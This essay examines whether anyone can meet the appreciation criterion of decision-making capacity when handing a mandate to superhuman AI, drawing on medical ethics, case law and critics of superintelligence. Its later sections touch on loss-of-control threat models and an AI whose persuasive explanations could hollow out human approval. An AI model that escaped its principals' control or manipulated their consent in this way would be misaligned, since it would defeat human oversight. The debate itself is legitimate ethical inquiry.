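# Whether anyone can meet the appreciation criterion when authorizing superhuman AI

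## Decision-making capacity and the question about superhuman AI

Decision-making capacity is the set of mental abilities a person needs before others must treat their decision as valid. The question comes up mostly in hospitals, where a patient who has capacity may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. If a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides, usually a relative. One of the required abilities is appreciation. To meet the appreciation criterion, a patient must grasp how the choice and its consequences bear on their own situation, beyond being able to recite the facts.

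Perhaps nobody meets the appreciation criterion when authorizing superhuman AI, meaning a system more capable than any human across the matters it handles. Someone, here called the principal, has to authorize such a system to act by giving it a mandate, which consists of a task and a set of powers. If no human can follow the system's plans, then perhaps neither the principal nor the engineers who built the system can grasp how the mandate will affect their own lives. It is unclear what would follow from that.

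For much of the history of Western medicine, doctors made the decisions, so there was little need for a concept of capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes an ancient Hippocratic text that tells physicians to conceal most things from the patient. The Nuremberg Code, a response to the Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent essential to medical research. From the 1970s on, bioethicists such as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress defended informed consent on grounds of patient autonomy, and ordinary care came to require it as well. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without informed consent does wrong even if the operation succeeds.

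Letting patients decide for themselves requires a way to tell which of them are able to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* traces the modern concept to this need and warns that wrongly finding capacity leaves a vulnerable person unprotected, while wrongly denying it takes away a capable person's power to direct their own life. The concept developed in practice, largely without help from philosophical theories of autonomy, which were too abstract to test anyone against and tended to count far too many decisions as non-autonomous. Because it was developed to distinguish between patients, it probably wasn't designed for a choice that the whole population might lack the capacity to make.

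### The four abilities

The standard account comes from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, whose *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) lists four abilities that the legal standards for competence include (most writers use "competence" and "capacity" interchangeably). The patient must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the situation and its consequences, and reason about the options. Appelbaum's *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007) turns these into questions a doctor can ask the patient. To check understanding, the doctor asks the patient to repeat the diagnosis and the proposed treatment in their own words. To check appreciation, the doctor asks what the patient believes is wrong with their health, what they expect treatment to do for them, and what they think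 will happen without it. To check reasoning, the doctor asks how the patient made the choice and why it is better than the alternative.

A person can understand the facts of her situation without appreciating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with dementia who has gangrene in her feet. She can tell her surgeons, correctly, that they want to amputate and that they think she may well die if they do not. But she does not believe that this applies to her, and she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

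The case comes from Abernethy's *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency* (1984) and closely resembles a Tennessee Court of Appeals case, *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978). Mary Northern, aged 72, had gangrene in both feet after frostbite and burns. The court put her chance of survival at 5 to 10% without amputation and about 50% with it. She was lucid and had a good memory, but the psychiatrist who examined her said she tended to think that soot or dirt had turned her feet black. When a judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, she answered "possibly". The judges wrote that they would have honored a refusal, however unreasonable it seemed to others, if she had shown that she understood her condition. They found that she could not or would not, and they authorized a state official to consent for her if her doctors certified an emergency. Complications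 then made surgery more dangerous, and the doctors never operated. She died that May of a blood clot from the gangrenous tissue.

Refusing amputation is not in itself a sign of incapacity. Appelbaum gives the example of a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer, who refuses the operation because she feels she has lived long enough and would rather keep her leg until she dies. Her regular doctor has noticed some confusion and thinks she may be depressed. Still, if she appreciates that she will probably die without the operation, and has the other three abilities, Appelbaum would consider her competent and her refusal would stand.

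Assessors judge capacity one decision at a time. The Tennessee Court of Appeals thought Northern generally of sound mind and found her incompetent only on the subject of her feet, amputation and death. Abernethy wanted a much stricter standard for incompetence, on which a patient loses the right to refuse only if generally incompetent. The patient must be unable to take in information even on emotionally neutral issues, and incapable of ordinary decisions unrelated to the crisis. Medicine has instead adopted the decision-specific approach. The puzzle about superhuman AI depends on that approach, because it allows that an able adult can have capacity for nearly every decision and lack it for one. The head of an AI laboratory is obviously competent in general, so under Abernethy's standard no plausible principal would ever fail.

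The abilities behind decision-making capacity come in degrees, but the verdict is yes or no because either the patient or someone else must have the final say. The threshold can vary, however. Appelbaum reports that in practice assessors demand more when the likely consequences are more serious, so the 75-year-old, whose life is at stake, would have to perform rather well. Some commentators object to this sliding scale. If the scale is right, a vague grasp of a superhuman system's plans would probably not be enough to authorize it, since that could be among the most consequential decisions anyone makes.

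### From patients to users of technology

Most of the literature on capacity concerns patients. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues (2019) applied the concept to people who use technology. Their fictional example, Joe, is a heart patient in the early stages of dementia with a pacemaker and an implanted defibrillator, a device that can restart his heart. Joe asks his cardiologist to turn the defibrillator off at the next visit, then goes home and changes his mind. A medical ethicist will want to know whether Joe understands enough to make this decision. Burton and colleagues add questions about the technology, such as whether the device should be able to decide not to resuscitate him and how hard it is for Joe to change his instructions once they are in the system.

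They also noticed that a patient like Joe only has to decide about the defibrillator, because a specialist will switch it off for him, whereas a user usually decides and acts in the same moment. They therefore proposed the term "decisional-executive capacity" for a user's fitness both to choose an action and to carry it out in a way they will later be happy with. One of their examples is an email typed while drunk. They argue that technology exposes people to actions with consequences that reach further than they can assess at the time, and one remedy they suggest is a 15-minute delay before a message is sent.

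The diagnosis fits superhuman AI fairly well, but the remedy of delay does not. Delay helps someone whose judgment will soon recover. The principal of a superhuman system may already be calm, sober and expert, and may be no better able to judge the decision after a year's reflection.

### Two mandates

Suppose the owner of a firm gives a superhuman system full power to run it for five years. The system sets prices, hires and fires, borrows money and signs contracts, and the owner cannot veto its decisions until the term ends. She has put her savings and most of her working life into the firm.

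Much weaker systems already run businesses. In July, the startup Skyfall AI planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and have its AI oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while human involvement shrank, according to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. By November, its system was running three businesses it had bought, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. One had grown its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. Someone who spends a million dollars on an online shop can probably picture most of what might go wrong, but this is harder for the owner in the imagined case because her system comes up with things she would not.

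Suppose the head of an AI laboratory lets a system direct the research that produces its successor. He chooses the goal and the budget. The system decides which ideas to try, how to train the new model and when the model is ready, and it runs more experiments than his staff could read about. His company's future will depend on what the new model is like.

This section assumes intent alignment in both cases. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He gave the same definition in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, where his example of a misaligned system was one that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. An aligned system can still make mistakes, just as a human assistant who is trying their hardest can. But it is not disloyal, so the assumption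 removes the most familiar reason for refusing to hand over power. The remaining question is whether the principal understands what they are agreeing to.

That grasp would have to extend to the later consequences of everything the system does under the mandate, including steps that the principal never saw or approved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, even with ordinary AI agents, a single high-level task can quickly set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents. Consent without a clear scope can expand to cover dealings with parties people never meant to authorize. Asking for approval at every step would probably not help, since cookie banners have mostly taught people to click without reading.

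The owner of the firm has defined no scope beyond the five years. The nearest equivalent in medicine is general consent to whatever the physician considers appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on informed consent, bioethicists usually disapprove of such consent, but the question of which decisions patients may delegate is complex and under-explored.

### The argument in steps

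The case against both mandates runs as follows.

1. A mandate is valid only if the principal appreciates it.
2. To appreciate a mandate, the principal must grasp its downstream effects on the principal's own situation.
3. Nobody can grasp those effects when the mandate goes to a superhuman system.
4. So no mandate to a superhuman system is valid.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to give one of them up.

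Step 1 comes from medicine, where, according to Appelbaum, an incompetent patient's consent is invalid. He was writing about treatment, which leaves open whether the rule also holds for firms and laboratories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that capacity to manage one's own affairs has a different history in law and works somewhat differently there. One argument for extending the rule is that an owner who cannot grasp what a choice will do to her seems to need protection for much the same reason that a patient does. An argument against is that people found companies and sign long contracts with only a vague idea of how things will turn out, and nobody questions their capacity to do so.

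Step 1 is also limited, even if it is true, because a mandate could meet the appreciation criterion and still wrong people who authorized nothing. The criterion concerns the principal's own situation, but a laboratory's new system may affect a great many others. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises this problem of bystanders for present-day agents.

The usual definitions give step 2 some support. Grisso and Appelbaum, in a passage quoted in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, say that appreciation fails when cognitive deficits or emotional states keep people from accepting that their disorder, or the potential consequences of treatment, are relevant to their own circumstances. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* defines appreciation as the ability to apply information, including the consequences of the decision, to oneself. But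 in the clinic somebody else usually knows roughly what those consequences are. Northern's doctors could tell her the odds, but she would not apply them to herself. Nobody can tell the owner of the firm her odds, so step 2 needs appreciation to cover more than the facts that someone could have disclosed to her. Whether it does depends on whether appreciation means accepting known facts about oneself, foreseeing where a choice will lead, or imagining what the outcomes would be like to live through.

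Step 3 is a claim about every human being, and medicine offers no real precedent for it. Failure can be very common in hospitals. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions, which estimated that as many as 48% were incompetent to consent to treatment. But about half of the patients could still decide, and relatives could step in for the others. If no human being met the criterion for a given kind of decision, nobody could step in, and the only party with a better grasp of the mandate than the principal would be the system asking for it.

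The closest published precursor to the argument is *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). It argues that informed consent to some kinds of AI is impossible because the service changes how it operates after the user accepts the terms, and the user cannot know in advance what it will become. It still holds that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed where institutions protect the user's autonomy. The paper is about missing information, whereas the appreciation criterion is about a missing ability, but that distinction may not hold when the information is missing because no human mind could use it.

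There are three ways to answer the argument. The first is to accept it and conclude that the owner's five-year grant and the laboratory head's commission are both invalid, despite his expertise. The second is to reject step 1 on the ground that a test everyone fails is a bad test. Those who take this view can appeal to the inclusivity constraint, the principle that an account of capacity is wrong unless most ordinary adults have capacity most of the time. The third is to reject step 2 or step 3 and say that the principal can appreciate the mandate. Perhaps appreciation does not require foresight. Or perhaps the owner can foresee enough, for instance that she may be ruined and will have no way to stop it, even if she cannot follow any of the system's plans.

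## Three readings of the appreciation criterion

Appreciation can mean accepting facts, foreseeing consequences or imagining outcomes, and whether the owner of the firm can appreciate her mandate depends partly on which meaning is used. A severely deluded patient will probably fail on all three. The owner is healthy and intelligent, so she could meet the criterion on one reading and fail it on another.

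### Accepting, foreseeing and imagining

On the acknowledgement reading, a person appreciates a choice if she accepts that the known facts apply to her. Hawkins (2023) writes in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* that assessors usually interpret the criterion this way, although lay people may expect "appreciation" to mean something else. Her example is a patient with psychosis in intensive care who understands that his doctors are telling him he is seriously ill, but believes that he is fine and that they are not really doctors. The elderly woman who talked about what she would do once her gangrenous feet had healed had much the same problem.

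Disbelief alone does not show that someone lacks appreciation. A Christian Scientist, for example, may believe that only prayer can heal her, whatever her doctor says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes her from a patient who has lost touch with reality, and clinicians must be able to do the same.

The acknowledgement reading comes from Grisso and Appelbaum, though their definition could also be read as requiring foresight. According to *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, patients must appreciate what the information means for their own situation, especially their illness and "the probable consequences of one's treatment options". In a hospital, the doctor has normally worked out those consequences already, so the patient only has to accept that they apply to her.

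On the anticipation reading, a person has to foresee what the choice will lead to in her own life. Hawkins shows how this differs from the acknowledgement reading with the case of Donna, adapted from Jodi Halpern's work. Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes who has adjusted well to losing one leg and goes willingly into surgery to lose the other. Her husband then tells her in hospital that he is leaving her for someone else. She refuses all treatment except comfort care, turning down even routine antibiotics, and dies of an infection. Donna passes the acknowledgement reading because she knows what will happen if she declines treatment and accepts that it will happen to her. But on Halpern's account, despair has given her false beliefs about what the rest of her life would be like, and no evidence can shift them while the despair lasts. She therefore probably fails the anticipation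 reading.

Depression may do something similar more slowly. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* reports Meynen's view that a competent person sees the world as a network of possibilities, each leading to others, and that depression distorts this perception. Yet depressed patients mostly do well on capacity tests. In one study of 92 inpatients with major depression, Grisso and Appelbaum found impaired appreciation in 11, impaired reasoning in 7 and impaired understanding in 5. The review suggests that measurement problems may explain these results. The tests may mainly check whether patients accept their diagnosis and the possible benefit of treatment, and someone could accept both and still be unable to see any future for herself.

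The imaginative reading comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They ask the patient to appreciate what living through each possible outcome would feel like, and to take this into account when deciding. This excludes people who can describe their options but cannot picture them. Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Broad concepts and messy realities*, give the example of a person with a learning disability who understands that they have been offered new housing but has trouble imagining life there. They suggest that visits or a trial stay might help. The imaginative reading is hard to apply because what someone can imagine is not easy to check. It may also exclude far too many people, since most of us are poor at predicting our own feelings.

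Buchanan and Brock added to the acknowledgement reading and had good reason to keep it. The woman with gangrene might have been able to picture life without feet vividly while still not believing that anything was wrong with her own.

### What assessors and judges look for

Assessors interpret the appreciation criterion differently. In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment, to see whether any would suit requests for assisted suicide. They found two main ways of testing appreciation. Some instruments check whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments. The best known of these is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which Grisso and Appelbaum helped develop. Others check whether patients can anticipate the potential consequences of their decision.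 Several do both, including the Competency Interview Schedule, which was written for psychiatric patients considering electroconvulsive therapy. Neither method tests whether patients can imagine what an outcome would be like.

Kupsch and colleagues left open whether the instruments rest on different concepts of capacity or on different interpretations of one concept. Either way, a patient like Donna could pass in one hospital and fail in another. They also concluded that no instrument would work for assisted suicide without some limitation or adjustment, since the instruments generally presuppose a patient choosing between treatments. The owner of the firm isn't choosing between treatments either, so anyone assessing her would have to pick a reading in order to write new questions.

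Judges rely heavily on appreciation. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* examined 131 judgments from England and Wales, nearly all from the Court of Protection, which specializes in mental capacity. It coded 1,416 passages in which a judge or an expert witness explained why someone had or lacked capacity. Appreciation was the rationale in 585 of them (41%), and the next most common rationale, the ability to grasp information, appeared in 20%. Appreciation was also the most common rationale for every diagnosis except intellectual disability, where the ability to grasp information was cited about as often.

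This is surprising because the word "appreciation" does not appear among the statutory criteria. According to the same study, the people who prepared the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* left it out on purpose because they expected it to cause complications. Its team, Kim and colleagues, found no good evidence that anyone meant to exclude the idea as well. They point to a 1995 report by the Law Commission, which had recommended how to define capacity. The report cited with approval a judge's remark that some people can understand information but their disability prevents them from believing it. This is almost exactly the acknowledgement reading. The 41% figure likewise includes passages that express the idea, whether or not the judge used the word.

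It is harder to say whether the judges wanted people to accept facts or to foresee consequences, because the study's category covers both. In 122 passages the question was whether the person had delusions or false memories, and in 239 it was whether they had insight into their condition or need for care. Both groups fit the acknowledgement reading. The remaining 247 passages are miscellaneous, and at least one looks more like a failure of foresight, because a man could not appreciate, despite overwhelming evidence, that a certain person would never look after him.

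The researchers counted the ability to imagine as a separate category, and it came up in 113 passages, or 8%. One person, for instance, struggled to picture herself in a different setting. So judges sometimes treat a failure of imagination as a reason to find incapacity, and rejecting the imaginative reading of appreciation doesn't show that imagination is irrelevant to capacity.

We can infer little from this about what a judge would require of the owner, because published cases tend to be hard ones and all but four of the 131 judgments cited some impairment of mind or brain.

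### The wording of the law

Under section 3(1) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people are unable to make a decision for themselves if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Under section 3(4), the relevant information includes the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of deciding one way or another, or of failing to decide.

Section 4(1) of Ontario's Health Care Consent Act requires that a person be able to understand the relevant information and "able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or lack of decision". In England, the foreseeable consequences are instead part of the information that a person must understand and use.

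Both provisions seem closer to the anticipation reading than to the other two, but they cover only the reasonably foreseeable consequences. These can be very different from what eventually happens, and nobody loses capacity because something unexpected happens. Neither provision specifies who must be able to foresee the consequences. This hardly matters in a hospital, where a doctor can tell the patient what to expect, but the owner has no such adviser.

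### Being able to appreciate and actually appreciating

The leading case on the Ontario wording is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). Professor Starson, who worked in physics, was in a psychiatric hospital with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. He refused medication, mainly because it dulled his thinking and kept him from his work. He also preferred his altered state to what he saw as the boredom of being normal. A review board found him incapable because, in its view, he almost totally denied his illness and did not appreciate the consequences of refusing treatment. Two lower courts and a majority of the Supreme Court disagreed. The majority held that a patient need not accept the doctor's diagnosis or describe the condition in negative terms, and Starson knew he had a condition even though he did not call it an illness.

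The Chief Justice dissented and would have let the board's finding stand. She adopted a legal commentator's three signs that a person can appreciate consequences. The person can acknowledge that the condition may affect them, can assess how treatment or the lack of it could affect their life, and does not base their choice substantially on a delusion. She lists acknowledgement and anticipation together and does not suggest that a person could have one without the other.

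The majority also held that the Act requires the ability to appreciate consequences, not actual appreciation, a distinction it called "subtle but important". In practice an assessor first asks whether the patient actually appreciates the purpose of the treatment, its foreseeable benefits and risks, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without it. A patient who appreciates all this has the ability, even if they weigh it differently from the doctor. If the patient does not, the assessor has to find out why, since the doctor may have explained things badly. The patient is incapable only if a mental disorder leaves them unable to appreciate the consequences. The board had faulted Starson for not appreciating that his condition might get worse, but nobody had asked him about that.

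This distinction gives the owner a partial defense. Suppose she has no idea what the system will do with her firm. If it could have told her in terms she would have followed, but she never asked, she is badly informed but her ability is intact. If the system has no plan yet for the fourth year, because the plan will depend on the first three, there is nothing for her to grasp, and her ignorance hardly shows that she lacks the ability. She lacks it only if there is something to explain and no explanation would make her understand it.

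Even then, she would be capable under Ontario law, because no mental disorder causes her inability. English law similarly requires the inability to come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The argument that nobody can appreciate a mandate to superhuman AI therefore needs a concept of appreciation that keeps the legal ability but drops the restriction on what can cause someone to lack it.

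### When little is foreseeable

If people must appreciate only the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a choice, it is unclear what they must appreciate when very little is foreseeable. One possibility is that the test becomes easier the stranger the system is, because there are fewer foreseeable consequences to appreciate. If the owner were handing the firm to her nephew instead, she would have to appreciate that he is careless with money, that he quarrels with suppliers, and that the firm could easily fail as a result. She cannot draw up such a list for the superhuman system, so she would have less to appreciate and could pass more easily.

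This isn't absurd, though it seems backwards, especially to anyone who thinks assessors should demand more of people when more is at stake. A capacity test is meant to assess the person, and the unpredictability of the future is not a defect in the owner. Someone who takes this view can still think the mandate reckless and want a law against it, without holding that the owner lacks the capacity to grant it.

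Another reading treats the lack of foresight as a fact that she has to appreciate. The English wording allows this, because the relevant information includes, but isn't limited to, information about foreseeable consequences. Nobody can tell her what the system will do, and that is surely relevant to whether she should hand over the firm. The Ontario wording fits this reading less well, but one could argue that an unpleasant surprise is itself a reasonably foreseeable consequence of giving full control to something nobody can predict.

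A recent decision lends this some support. In the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Julius v. Klukach* (2025), Julius Ohenhen, a 52-year-old with a history of schizophrenia, wanted to stop taking antipsychotic medication that made him drowsy and nauseous. The board had found him incapable. He blamed his old criminal offenses on youth rather than illness, and he took the medication mainly to keep the police away. The judge held that the board had asked the wrong question. To appreciate the foreseeable consequences, a patient has to be open to the possibility of a bad outcome, even if he thinks it less likely than his doctor does. The issue was whether Ohenhen could appreciate that his plan might fail, not whether it probably would. He intended to reduce the dose gradually with medical help and to resume the medication if his symptoms returned, which the judge took as evidence that he could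 appreciate the risk.

By this standard, the owner would have to be open to the possibility that the mandate will go badly, but she would not have to understand how that would happen. The judge also found Ohenhen capable while admitting that a relapse might later leave him unable to change course. If he had capacity despite that risk, the owner probably has it despite being unable to veto anything for five years.

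But the owner's case differs from Ohenhen's in two ways. Relapse was a familiar danger that Ohenhen's psychiatrist could describe in detail, while the owner may face some dangers that nobody has thought of. Ohenhen's willingness to return to the medication was also part of the evidence in his favor. The owner cannot point to a plan for turning back, because she has given up the power to carry one out, so she would need some other way to show that she takes the possibility of failure seriously.

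Treating unpredictability as a fact to be appreciated seems the better of the two approaches, but it could still become a formality. Anyone can repeat that nobody knows what the system will do, just as the woman with gangrene could repeat what her surgeons had told her. An assessor would have to find out whether the owner believes it. If the owner agrees that the system is unpredictable but then buys a house with dividends she is counting on in the third year, she may not believe what she agreed to.

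### The owner's mandate on each reading

On the acknowledgement reading, the owner has to accept a few facts. The system will run the firm for five years, and she will not be able to overrule it. It will do things that would never have occurred to her. It is trying to do what she wants, but it can still make mistakes, and a large one could ruin her because her savings are in the firm. Nobody can give her reliable odds. Accepting these facts requires no technical knowledge, and an adult who can take out a mortgage can do it.

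She could still fail. Suppose she agrees that she has no veto but keeps assuring her staff that she will step in if the system tries to close the old workshop. If she corrects herself when someone shows her the contract, she had the ability all along. If nothing can convince her, whether she fails depends on the reason. Grisso and Appelbaum attribute failures of appreciation to cognitive deficits or emotional states, and it is unclear whether ordinary wishful thinking is enough. Even if she fails, another owner in the same position could pass. The second step of the argument, that she must grasp the mandate's downstream effects on her own situation, is therefore false on the acknowledgement reading. She only has to accept what is known, including that many of those effects are unknown.

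If appreciation means anticipating the effects of a decision, whether the owner can meet the criterion depends on how much detail it requires. She can foresee in outline that the firm may grow, shrink or collapse, that she may become rich or lose her savings, and that she will spend five years with little to do there. If an outline is enough, as *Julius v. Klukach* suggests, an ordinary adult can grasp the downstream effects, and the third step, that nobody can grasp them, is false.

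If the criterion requires her to foresee what the system will do and how each decision will affect her, she fails it, and so would everyone else. But she would also fail it if she gave a human manager the same powers, since she could not say what he would do in the fourth year either. A defender of the argument must therefore require a level of detail that people can reach with human managers but not with a superhuman system. Such a level may exist, because the owner knows roughly the range of things managers do, including how they ruin companies, from what other managers have done before. If the system's decisions could fall well outside that range, her outline might omit the outcomes that would matter most to her. The system might, for example, turn the firm into a business she would be ashamed to own, in an industry that does not exist yet.

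The imaginative reading is the most demanding. She would have to imagine what it would be like to lose her savings at sixty, or to own a thriving company in which she no longer understands anything. She can probably imagine bankruptcy to some extent, since she may know people who have been through it. It is less clear that she can imagine having nothing to do at the firm she built, and she cannot imagine living with an outcome that nobody can describe to her. If appreciation requires her to imagine all the important possibilities, the argument against the mandate looks strong.

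However, the imaginative reading has the least support in practice. Judges seldom mention imagination, and neither of the usual tests of appreciation measures it. On this reading, an ordinary adult might well fail the criterion when choosing a career or deciding to have a child. Buchanan and Brock were also writing about patients, who can usually ask a doctor or another patient what a treatment is like. They did not say what a person should imagine when there is nobody to ask.

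## The view that universal failure makes the delegation invalid

If appreciation requires detailed foresight, or the ability to imagine every important outcome, then perhaps nobody can appreciate a mandate to superhuman AI. One response is to accept this and conclude that every such mandate is invalid, no matter how capable the principal is.

Consent matters because it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong someone. If a stranger took over the owner's firm and ran it for five years without asking her, he would wrong her even if he doubled her profits. The company that supplies the superhuman system does much the same thing to her firm. The only difference is that she agreed, so if her agreement is invalid, the company wrongs her too.

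According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many health professionals use a checklist of four conditions for valid consent: the patient has capacity, receives all the relevant information, understands it, and chooses voluntarily. If the owner lacked capacity, her signature would not be valid consent, even if the supplier told her everything it knew and put no pressure on her.

A requirement doesn't generally lapse because it is hard or even impossible to meet, though holding people to it may seem unfair. If a fire destroys all the evidence against a murderer, the prosecution still has to prove guilt, so the murderer goes free. The requirement also remains when everyone fails to meet it together. Suppose a gas leak leaves a whole village confused for one night, and a salesman persuades forty people to sign away their houses. He could not defend the contracts by pointing out that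 everyone else in the village was just as confused.

Some will think the criterion doesn't suit the owner's case because, unlike the villagers, she doesn't fall short of her own usual abilities. A defender of the view would answer that the cause of the confusion is irrelevant. The contracts are invalid because the villagers had little idea what they were giving up, and the owner, who can foresee her own future only vaguely, may not be much better off.

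### Why higher stakes demand more

The case against the mandate is stronger if the sliding scale is right and riskier decisions demand more capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the scale with a cooking student who can make a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. If she fails at home, she eats scrambled eggs for breakfast, but if she fails in an entrance test, she may lose her place at chef school. Her ability is the same in both cases, but a one-in-ten chance of failure is much easier to accept at breakfast. Buchanan and Brock give the moral rationale that a threshold for capacity has to balance people's freedom to choose against their welfare, so it should rise when a mistaken choice would do more harm.

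Roughly, if *p* is the chance that someone misjudges her own interests and *L* is what she loses if she does, an assessor who tolerates an expected loss of *T* will require *p* to be no more than *T*/*L*. Suppose *T* is $2,000. If the owner could cancel the mandate after a month and would lose at most $20,000 by then, the assessor could accept a 10% chance of misjudgment. If she cannot cancel and could lose $2 million, the acceptable chance falls to 0.1%. No assessor could measure these quantities, but the example shows why the scale is strictest for irreversible mandates. A power to cancel caps the loss, and without it one early mistake can lead to many others before the owner can do anything. The laboratory head's loss may have no cap, because he may never be able to undo the release of a bad successor.

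Critics object that a person's ability doesn't depend on what is at stake. Culver and Gert add that a patient is found competent partly so that she can decide about the treatment however she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the higher threshold does seem to be about protection rather than ability. If the critics are right, someone who wants to stop the owner because she could lose everything is asking for a safety rule and should not present it as a finding about her ability.

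The scale must also have a limit, since patients can competently choose to die. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a long-term dialysis patient who cannot have a transplant and accepts death as the only escape from a life she finds unbearable. Death is completely irreversible, but she knows what dialysis is like and that she will die if she stops. The owner has no comparable knowledge of what she herself is choosing. Since irreversibility alone doesn't disqualify anyone, a defender of the view should probably rely on the combination of irreversibility and ignorance.

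### Miller's paradox

Miller (2017), in *Responsible research for the construction of maximally humanlike automata*, provides a precedent for the idea that some AI research is impermissible because nobody could give the consent it requires. Miller considered attempts to build a machine that people could not tell from a human being, even after about two hours with it. The party who cannot consent is the machine, and Miller calls this problem a paradox of unattainable informed consent.

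1. Researchers need the informed consent of any subject with the moral status of a human being.
2. If nobody can tell the machine from a human, there is no immediate reason to deny it that status.
3. The last stage of the work, when the researchers assemble the tested parts into a whole, is research on the machine.
4. The machine cannot consent to this stage, because it does not exist until the stage is over.
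5. So the research needs a consent it cannot get, and ethics committees should reject it.

One objection is that nobody asks a fetus for permission to be born. Miller replies that gestation isn't research, since nobody is testing a hypothesis or comparing the fetus with a control group. Another objection is that the designers could consent on the machine's behalf, as parents do for a child. Miller answers that parents consent to an experiment on an existing child, whereas the designers would be consenting to research that creates its subject. A third question is whether the finished machine would have agreed if it had been able to. Miller thinks this may have no answer, and adds that the machine might say no.

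Miller then considers two gradual solutions. Researchers could build a series of machines, each slightly more humanlike than the last, and ask each one for its consent. Or they could assemble a single machine part by part and ask again after each addition, until it could answer. Both approaches have two problems. The researchers would need a way to know when a machine really understood the question, and if a machine understood and refused, they would already have done the work it was refusing.

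Miller's argument is open to doubt. Assembling a machine may not be research on a subject if no subject exists until the machine is complete. Miller also holds that the research is wrong if the machine might later refuse, yet allows parents to consent to research that benefits a fetus, even though the child may grow up to object.

The paradox applies differently to human principals. The owner already exists and can say yes, but her consent may be invalid. In both cases, the thought is that people should not act when consent is necessary but unattainable. The gradual approach is more promising for her than for the machine, because she can refuse each increase in the system's powers before it happens. But she would then be granting a series of limited mandates instead of the five-year one.

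### Failing to understand and not being asked

Several critics of superhuman AI complain that consent is missing, but they mostly mean the consent of everyone who would have to live with the results. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman, according to Häggström, had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

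The passengers fully understand the offer, so this complaint is that they were not asked. Ignorance is only an aggravating factor. Nobody has reliable odds of catastrophe for a new AI model, and Häggström takes this as a further reason for restraint.

Häggström asks for democratic consent, rather than informed consent from each person, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. According to Häggström, Hansson holds that informed consent requires a veto, because without one individuals can't opt out. But if everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affects many people, and technological progress would stop.

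The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes both complaints in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), an essay he later expanded into *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks it deeply wrong that the discussion sidelines nearly all of humanity, and he doubts that the people in charge would understand what they were doing. He imagines a chief executive whose AI system gets the results she wants by methods she can barely follow. Its advice is good every time, and eventually her role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". The system's explanations would not be enough, because she could not be sure that it wouldn't have argued just as well for a different decision.

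Aguirre compares a person controlling superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors under bylaws that require the company to do what the fern wants. The bylaws give the company something like intent alignment, but the fern still doesn't authorize anything the company does, because it understands none of it. Of these critics, Aguirre comes closest to the argument from appreciation, though the comparison is exaggerated, since the owner, unlike a fern, knows that she has handed over her firm and might lose it.

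Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue from predicted harm. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares says that developers grow these systems rather than craft them, which makes them unpredictable, and that humanity would not get a second try. He wants an international ban.

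In this argument, lack of understanding is a reason to expect disaster, and the disaster would be no less likely if everyone on Earth consented. A critical review in Lawfare objects that the argument depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first two do not arise for the owner, whose system is assumed to be aligned. They could arise for the laboratory head if his system, by an honest mistake, produces a misaligned successor.

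Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published the statement in October 2025. The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

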